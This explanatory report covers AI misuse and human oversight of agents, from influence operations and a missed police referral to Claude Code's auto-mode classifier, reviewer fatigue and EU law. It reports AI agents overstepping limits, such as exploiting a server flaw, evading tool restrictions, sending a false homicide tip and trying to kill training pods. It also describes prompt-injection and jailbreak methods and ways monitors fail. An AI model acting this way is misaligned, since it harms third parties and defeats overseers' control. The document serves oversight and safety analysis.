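The Russian group ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), it used the model to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

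Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. These reports gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the operation, but the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate their success, so the fact-checks and denials are better evidence of its reach. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

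The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered their articles to small and medium-sized news sites. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

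The earliest article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the fake journalists published articles for about 15 months. OpenAI may have caught the accounts in less time, since the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning. It is even less certain how long OpenAI took to catch the Russian accounts. One of the incidents in their operators' reports took place in May 2026, five months before OpenAI announced the bans.

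Neither group needed a jailbreak for most of this work. A request to edit an article about the Middle East is permitted and contains nothing that a classifier for dangerous content should flag. The deception lay in who was asking and what they did with the text. To establish that, investigators have to look beyond the conversations, for example by checking whether a journalist or institute exists. In a similar case in August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which Paganini (2026) calls a fake think tank in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

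Banning the accounts ended the groups' access to ChatGPT but did not remove the published articles. OpenAI shared information on both cases with the authorities. It did not publicly name the outlets that printed the Iranian articles, so readers couldn't tell from the announcement which articles to distrust.

### The account OpenAI did not report

Even after investigators identify a dangerous user, it can be difficult to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described gun violence. Staff reviewed it, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

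O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Reviewers had considered referring the account to the police, but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules then required. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that employees disagreed about it. Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says in its post *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen people reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

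The shooter also got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province claims that reviewers recommended a referral and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It also argues that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. No court has tested these allegations, and outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was because OpenAI has declined to give the province the chats.

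Providers have reason to be cautious about referring banned users to the police. Suppose one in 1,000 people banned for violent content will go on to attack somebody. Referring them all would give the police 999 false alarms for each valuable warning. Edelson quotes OpenAI's concern that officers who arrive unannounced could distress a young person. People may also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot if they expect a police visit, and some of them would miss useful advice.

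The police can check things that a provider can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. A case that looks doubtful from the chats alone may become much clearer with those facts. This is a good reason to refer some cases before the provider is sure, especially when the possible harm is a mass shooting and a mistaken referral would mean a short conversation with an officer.

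OpenAI has since moved in this direction. It now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it considers a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. This is a significant concession, though she made it after the attack and two days after ministers questioned the company.

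She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months earlier. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, but OpenAI did not answer. If they took effect before the shooting, there was still time to reopen the cases of accounts that reviewers had already banned, which was necessary for the new criteria to affect them.

Critics disagree about what the law should require. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, points out that restricting access to chatbots wouldn't settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) wants companies to disclose more about their practices instead of reporting more users to the police. Publishing the number of police referrals and the criteria for them would let outsiders assess the trade-off without exposing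 anyone's conversations.

### What the caught cases prove

These cases show that providers can detect serious misuse that a model's training didn't prevent, and that people can then limit some of the damage. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because providers can report only the misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. According to WDBO, Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse.

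The total number of bans has the same limitation. If Anthropic's 832 banned accounts were 90 per cent of those that misused Claude for hacking, Anthropic missed about 92, but if they were 10 per cent, it missed nearly 7,500. A rise in bans could mean that misuse had increased or that detection had improved.

The cases also don't show that people notice attacks that software misses. Software was first to flag the Tumbler Ridge account and probably the espionage campaign. It is unclear from the published accounts what first drew OpenAI's attention to the October influence operations. People contributed most clearly afterwards, by connecting accounts, confirming what had happened and deciding whom to tell.

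Providers could estimate what they miss by comparing two ways of finding misuse. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) / found by both

If software finds 80 malicious campaigns, outside reports identify 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 160. The provider has found 90 of them and missed about 70. This estimate assumes the two methods are independent. An attacker who hides well from the software probably hides well from outsiders too, so the true number missed is likely higher.

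A provider could test its reviewers more directly by hiring red-teamers to run imitation campaigns without telling them, then measuring how many the reviewers notice and how long it takes. If reviewers noticed 40 of 50, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably lie between about 66 and 90 per cent. In related work, the UK AI Security Institute published early lessons in July 2026 from attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. Imitation campaigns would give providers the detection rates and delays that case reports leave out, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers thought to try.

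## Attended and unattended operation

Providers search for misuse across all their customers, but they often can't tell whether one customer's system is working as intended. A $900 refund may be routine for an airline but absurd for a bookshop, whose staff are much more likely than the provider to notice it. The customer deploying the system also decides what it may do and how closely people watch it.

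### From approving everything to watching nothing

| What people do | Example | What they can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A coding agent that asks before it runs each command | Any harmful action they recognise |
| Approve selected actions | A personal agent that reads email freely but asks before it sends or pays | Harm from the selected actions |
| Respond to alarms | A coding agent with a classifier that checks its commands | Harm from actions that set off the alarm in time |
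| Read a sample afterwards | A bank's customer chatbot | Further cases of a fault they have found |
| Nothing | An agent that never asks, with logs that nobody reads | Nothing |

Anthropic's Claude Code recently moved towards unattended operation. It used to ask permission for each action unless the user had told it not to. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

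A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds oversight to those sessions but removes some for users who read every permission prompt.

Auto mode also makes it practical to leave an agent unattended. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. The work is attended in the sense that engineers can reject faulty code before anyone uses it. But while the agents run overnight, only the classifier can block an irreversible action.

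A bank could not have staff approve every chatbot answer without making customers wait, so reading a sample is more realistic. By the repeated-tries formula, reviewers who read a random 2 per cent of conversations have an 87 per cent chance of reading at least one of 100 faulty ones, but only a 2 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once. Sampling is therefore good for finding a wrong answer that the chatbot gives every day, but it will almost always miss a single fraudulent payment.

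A personal agent with access to email and payments needs several kinds of oversight at once. Its owner can let it read and draft freely, require approval for payments and messages to strangers, and review its other actions once a week. Software practitioners already combine methods this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that they set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works or review the result afterwards, and that the amount of oversight depends on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Time pressure is a poor reason to reduce oversight, because being in a hurry doesn't reduce the user's risk of a bad payment.

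### Why agents raise the stakes

Prompt injection lets someone without an account attack an agent. A successful attack produces actions as well as text, so the agent may send a file, delete data or spend money before anyone reads the exchange.

A flaw in the chatbot Grok could expose personal data when a user only asked it to summarise a malicious web page. In a controlled demonstration, researchers at the security company Adversa AI prepared such a page, and Grok sent the data to an outside address when asked for a summary. According to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation. There is no confirmed case of criminals using the flaw.

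Adversa reported the flaw to Grok's developer on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August, 11 weeks later. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix. A company whose employees used Grok could not repair the model, but it could have switched off web browsing or blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses. It would first have had to hear about the flaw from the developer or the researchers, or notice the strange connections itself.

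A permission prompt might not have helped the user much. Asking for a summary is harmless, and a request to open a web address looks like ordinary browsing unless the user inspects the address closely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of approving agents' actions, because judging an action may require information that isn't part of it. For example, if an agent copies a customer list into a folder and asks an hour later to make the folder public, a person who has forgotten the first step could approve the second without realising that it leaks the list.

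Attackers can also target the person who approves an agent's actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and other work on "approval laundering", where the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind warning about attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests, or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A deployer that relies on approval therefore has to protect the approval prompt, for example by having separate software generate it from the actual command instead of letting the agent describe its own plans.

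### A false tip with no attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four groups of actions that Claude took on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

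In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to remember somebody near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

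The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to find the mistake and another nine to report it. The police called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

The tip did little damage because the police website had marked it as spam and never passed it on. The police learned of it only from Anthropic. If the tip had gone to a child-protection office with no spam filter, an investigator might have visited a family weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

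Most of the delay came from detection, so a faster reporting procedure would have saved nine days at most. The test was effectively unattended, although Anthropic kept records it could later use to work out what had happened. An alert whenever an agent submitted a form to a government website could have brought the tip to someone's attention the same day. The alert would have been easy to write, but someone would first have had to anticipate that a model practising on web pages would report a murder.

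According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction was blocking Claude. The company shut down the process that had sent the tip, added a validation step for future tests and changed its training. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. By taking this sensible precaution, the company admitted that its monitoring had not been good enough.

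### How well people supervise

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, which are among the best available on how people supervise agents, show that users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, but they may do so for many reasons besides safety.

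A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

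Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results did not change with session length.

The classifier let 116 commands through, and testers stopped only six of them. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Adding a tired person to the automated check therefore gave almost no extra protection in this experiment. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier flagged would have caught 89.6 per cent, hardly more than the classifier caught alone.

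The testers may have been less careful than real users, because a mistake in the test environment would not have destroyed their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to make auto mode the default. But real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier on commands like these.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

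Psychologists found similar lapses long before language models existed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched a clock-like dial for rare, irregular movements. Their detection rate fell sharply within half an hour. Dangerous commands are also rare, and a developer trying to finish a program has more distractions than Mackworth's subjects had.

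Reliable automation creates a different problem by making people less watchful. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants with a usually reliable automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to warn them about. Participants without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. This shows that people with the aid had partly stopped looking for themselves, but not that they did worse overall, because the comparison covers only the aid's failures.

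Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to agents and argues that supervising them gradually weakens the skills needed to do it well. Beginners may never acquire those skills. A programmer who has approved an agent's code for three years without writing any may be a poor judge of whether it is safe.

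Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users, though not necessarily worse. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. According to Anthropic, they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

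This explanation is plausible, and it describes how a good manager treats a competent employee. But the figures count interruptions and don't measure whether they prevented any harm. People who dislike the agent probably leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. To intervene when something goes wrong, people also have to notice it, which takes the kind of attention that faded in the experiment.

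Bad approval prompts make review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even an alert reviewer can't make a good decision from the prompt alone.

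These weaknesses matter more when a law relies on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used in government. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make things worse by falsely reassuring the public about a flawed system and letting agencies and vendors blame the employee who approved its decision.

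Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before submitting both to public review. He wrote mainly about algorithms that advise officials on decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Agents act much faster and ask for many more decisions, so his doubts about approval apply at least as strongly to them. Those doubts apply less to a reviewer who looks for patterns in last week's records, because that person isn't deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation.

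### Fewer interruptions and more power to act

A deployer can ask for fewer decisions and choose them more carefully. An interruption is worthwhile when:

chance of harm × size of harm × chance the reviewer stops it > cost of interrupting

Suppose one command in 1,000 of a certain kind would do $5,000 of damage, and each prompt to review a command costs 50 cents of a developer's time. In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers stopped 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent late in a session. At those rates, a prompt prevents an average of 85 cents of damage early on, which justifies its cost, but only 25 cents later, which doesn't. Removing the least useful prompts can therefore make the remaining ones more valuable, if shorter sequences of prompts keep reviewers alert.

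*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to decide which actions to refer to a person. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest, based on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Sorting the actions is difficult because overly broad categories lead the software to block safe actions too, while overly fine ones make the rules hard to maintain.

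Even a careful list has gaps, as the police form showed, and a permission that made sense when it was granted may be wrong days later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between constantly approving actions and relying on an automated reviewer whose reasons they couldn't inspect.

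People can also review larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that users of the main agent platforms can now do more than approve or reject an action. They can review a plan before work starts, change a proposed action, see a warning when a step is irreversible, or redirect the agent halfway through. Plans are easier to judge than isolated commands because they show what the agent is trying to achieve. Reviewing a plan helps only if the agent follows it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research showing that experienced developers tend to assume it will.

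Making an agent's actions reversible reduces the need to catch harmful ones beforehand. A personal agent could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, move deleted files to a folder where they stay for a month, and pay from an account holding only $200. These measures work even if nobody recognises an attack as it happens. But nobody can recall a secret once the agent has sent it to a stranger, so disclosures deserve a stricter rule than deletions. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

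A person who receives an alarm also needs the power to act on it. After earlier incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts someone, so preventing harm doesn't depend on how quickly that person responds. The classifier would probably have missed the false police tip, because the agent that sent it had permission to be online.

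A help-desk employee who notices that the company's chatbot is approving false refunds should be able to switch it off without getting a director's approval first. If the employee is wrong, customers may wait hours for help. A deployer can shorten that wait with a fallback, such as passing customers to human staff. The deployer also has to make clear that nobody will punish an employee for a reasonable false alarm, or employees will not use the switch.

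*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that deployers train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and give them regular practice at the underlying work. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from older kinds of automation, so a deployer should test whether they help its own staff. It could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command among the real prompts, as Anthropic did, and count how many reviewers stop it.

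Automated checks need testing as well. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode's classifier, then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so this result is weak evidence of how the newer models would handle attacks designed for them. Even without permission checks, recent Claude models resisted almost all the attacks, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

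The classifier did worse in a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 253 actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode. The classifier should have blocked 142 of them but missed 115 of those, or 81 per cent. The test predates Anthropic's improvements, and its cases were harder because an action can exceed a user's wishes without looking dangerous. The person who gave the instruction knows best what it meant, so a well-timed question to the user is most useful in these cases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

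### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Three of its articles divide the work between provider and deployer:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
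| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |

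Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty is close to the authority an employee needs to stop a system, but it falls on the organisation.

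Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European bank that uses AI to score loan applicants therefore does not have to comply with Article 26 until 2 December 2027.

The United States has no general federal law that requires private companies to monitor the AI they deploy. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It recommends that organisations plan how to monitor a system after release, collect reports from users, allow people to appeal or override decisions, respond to incidents and shut the system down if necessary. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI continuously,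 train the people who operate it and provide human oversight with suitable safeguards against failure.

The European duties don't cover much of what deployers now run. A shop's customer chatbot or a company's coding agent is usually not high-risk under the Act, even if the agent can delete the company's database. Someone who uses a personal agent for private email and shopping doesn't count as a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, but the danger from an agent also depends on what it can access.

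The rules also don't specify how good oversight must be. Article 14 requires it to be effective and in proportion to the risk, but sets no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch and no time limit for catching them. Neither Article 26 nor the American framework limits how many decisions one person may handle in an hour. An employer could give a trained and authorised employee 400 approvals a day and never measure how many bad ones got through. Regulators could ask for that measurement, as Green proposed, and it would take fairly little work to produce, since Anthropic's experiment needed only one altered prompt per session.

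## The argument for continuing human oversight

The argument for keeping people involved in running AI systems has four premises:

1. New jailbreaks will keep appearing.
2. Automated safeguards will miss some of them at first.
3. The jailbreaks they miss can do serious harm, and they do less if somebody notices early.
4. People notice or judge correctly some things that automated systems don't, at a cost that organisations can bear.

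Therefore, organisations should not leave systems that can do serious harm unattended.

Classifiers would stay in place under continued human oversight, and a person wouldn't have to approve every action. The argument for oversight doesn't apply to systems that can do little harm.

The premises work like factors in a multiplication:

yearly value of human oversight = new attacks per year × share the software misses × share of those that people notice × harm avoided by noticing one early

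Suppose a company's agent faces ten new attacks a year, the software misses half of them, human reviewers notice three in ten of the attacks it misses, and noticing one early saves $50,000. Oversight is then worth $75,000 a year, which would pay for much of a reviewer's time. If noticing an attack early saves only $500, oversight is worth $750 a year. Because the value is the product of these four factors, the argument for oversight fails if any one of them is close to zero.

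### Defences that have held

Some defences have resisted attack for a long time. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers went more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. Companies also replace their leading models every few months, and if a defence outlasts the model it protects, criminals may never get a jailbreak that works.

But an earlier version of the same defence also had a good record until UK AISI beat it with an automated method. The same method also beat the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5, without starting from an attack written by a person. Because one new method defeated two companies' defences, a long record is weak evidence that a defence will withstand methods nobody has tried yet.

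These records also cover only universal jailbreaks in a few heavily defended subjects, such as chemical weapons. A bank whose chatbot can approve refunds has to worry about a narrow jailbreak that gets it to approve them improperly, and probably nobody has spent 1,700 hours looking for one.

The premise that attacks will keep succeeding would become doubtful if several generations of models each went a year without a successful attack in any subject, including attacks found by automated search. Nothing close to that has happened, and Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex. Even if models met that standard, deployers would have much the same reason to keep monitoring them, because prompt injection and agents' own mistakes would remain.

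### Faster and better monitors

Software can check every request within seconds and doesn't get tired. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. According to Anthropic, the auto mode classifier flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person reading the log the next morning would have been too late to stop them.

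Monitors also improve quickly. Apollo Research retested the strengthened auto mode classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

Software can look for attacks that no single request reveals. UK AISI found that defences which judge one exchange at a time have difficulty stopping its automated attack method, so it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes doing this with a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether a batch of recent requests differs from ordinary ones by more than chance would explain.

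The main difficulty is that harmless requests dilute the attack. If an attacker sends 500 requests on a day when other users send a million, the attack makes up 0.05 per cent of the batch and barely changes it. The same 500 requests would stand out in a single account's traffic, but the attacker can spread them across several accounts.

These are good reasons to make software the first line of defence, but they don't refute the premise, which is only that software misses some new attacks at first. The auto mode classifier improved because people at Apollo had found attacks it missed. Piet and colleagues' self-updating detector kept up with gradual changes but missed most attacks of two unfamiliar kinds. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

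The speed of software limits what people can do. A reviewer who starts work at nine can't stop a four-minute attack that happened overnight, so people are most useful against attacks that continue or recur.

### What early notice saves

If attackers use a bypass 50 times a day, they will have used it 500 times if somebody finds it after ten days, but only 50 times if somebody finds it after one. Repairs take time too:

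total uses = uses per day × (days until somebody notices + days to repair)

With a one-day repair, the totals are 550 and 100, so early notice still prevents 450 uses. It prevents more if the bypass spreads. If use is 50 on the first day and grows by 20 per cent daily, attackers will use the bypass about 1,300 times in the first ten days.

Reading even a small sample of conversations can shorten the delay. Suppose those 50 uses occur among 5,000 daily conversations with a company's chatbot, and an employee reads 100 conversations chosen at random. At three minutes each, this takes five hours. The employee has a 63 per cent chance each day of reading at least one of the attacks. If the employee recognises an attack only half the time, the daily chance of noticing one falls to 39 per cent. Noticing the bypass would then take two and a half days on average, and attackers would have used it about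 130 times by then.

The calculation assumes that every use does the same harm, which is roughly true of false refunds or spam. It doesn't work when the first success does most of the damage, as when an agent sends a customer list to a stranger. To prevent that kind of harm, somebody has to approve the action beforehand, or the agent must not be able to take it.

### Downloadable models and the adaptation buffer

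Attackers can avoid being noticed by downloading an open-weight model, removing its safeguards and running it on a private computer. If that model gives them the same help as ChatGPT, a reviewer who catches them on ChatGPT may prevent very little.

This objection doesn't apply to harm that depends on access to a particular system. A downloaded model can't approve refunds at somebody else's bank or read a company's email. The attacker has to deceive the agent the company has connected to those systems, and the company can monitor that agent even if it runs on an open-weight model.

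The objection is much stronger for skills such as hacking, which are equally useful wherever an attacker gets them. The best reply is that protecting the leading systems gains time. This is UK AISI's "adaptation buffer", which starts when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and ends when malicious people can practically use it:

length of buffer = date when attackers can use the capability − date when defenders can foresee it

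The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the buffer is temporary. The first model with a given ability may be extremely expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to indefinitely prevent a fixed level of AI ability from spreading would be ineffective and damaging to freedom.

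Defenders can lengthen the buffer by using safeguards and delays in releasing open-weight models to postpone attackers' access to the capability, or by using better forecasts to start preparing earlier. The buffer helps only if defenders use the time, and Toner's examples of how to do so include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, expanding disease monitoring and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for adaptation, because controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

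Human monitoring helps preserve the buffer, the time before open-weight models match a leading model's abilities, because an unnoticed jailbreak of the leading model ends it early for anyone who has the jailbreak. Suppose open-weight models take five months to match a new hacking ability. Criminals who find a jailbreak in the first week and go unnoticed have the ability for almost all of that time. If the provider notices and fixes the weakness in three days, they lose the ability until they find another jailbreak.

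The buffer's value depends on how long it lasts, and in hacking it has probably been shrinking. By July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's measure of the gap between open-weight and leading closed models had shrunk to four to seven months. That is long enough to install many software patches, but probably too short to overhaul the security of a national power grid. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks, especially if AI advances very quickly. The buffer is therefore a good reason to watch a leading model closely in the months after its release, but it won't keep a dangerous skill from criminals for years.

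### Fatigue, habit and privacy

People find jailbreaks that software has missed. Piet and colleagues examined by hand the 1,200 supposedly harmless requests in their dataset that had produced toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. At a minute per request, this would take 20 hours, while reading all of the nearly 20,000 requests would take more than 300.

People can also know things that software has to guess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier let 17 per cent of them through, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed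 code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If Claude asks, the user can quickly say whether they have.

But people get worse at this with repetition, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did within a single session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of a similar decline over months. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had written for public software projects, and compared each person's earliest reviews with the latest:

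| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28 per cent became less so. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 38 per cent in January 2025 to 29 per cent in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

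The agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against this explanation, since new reviewers should also have approved more of the code if it had improved. But they had no direct measure of code quality, so the study is decent evidence that reviewers looked less closely and weak evidence that more bad code got through.

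An organisation may not notice when its reviewers stop paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. The risk grows with the number of agents, because their activity compounds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that poor oversight may reinforce itself. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach an agent that bad actions are acceptable.

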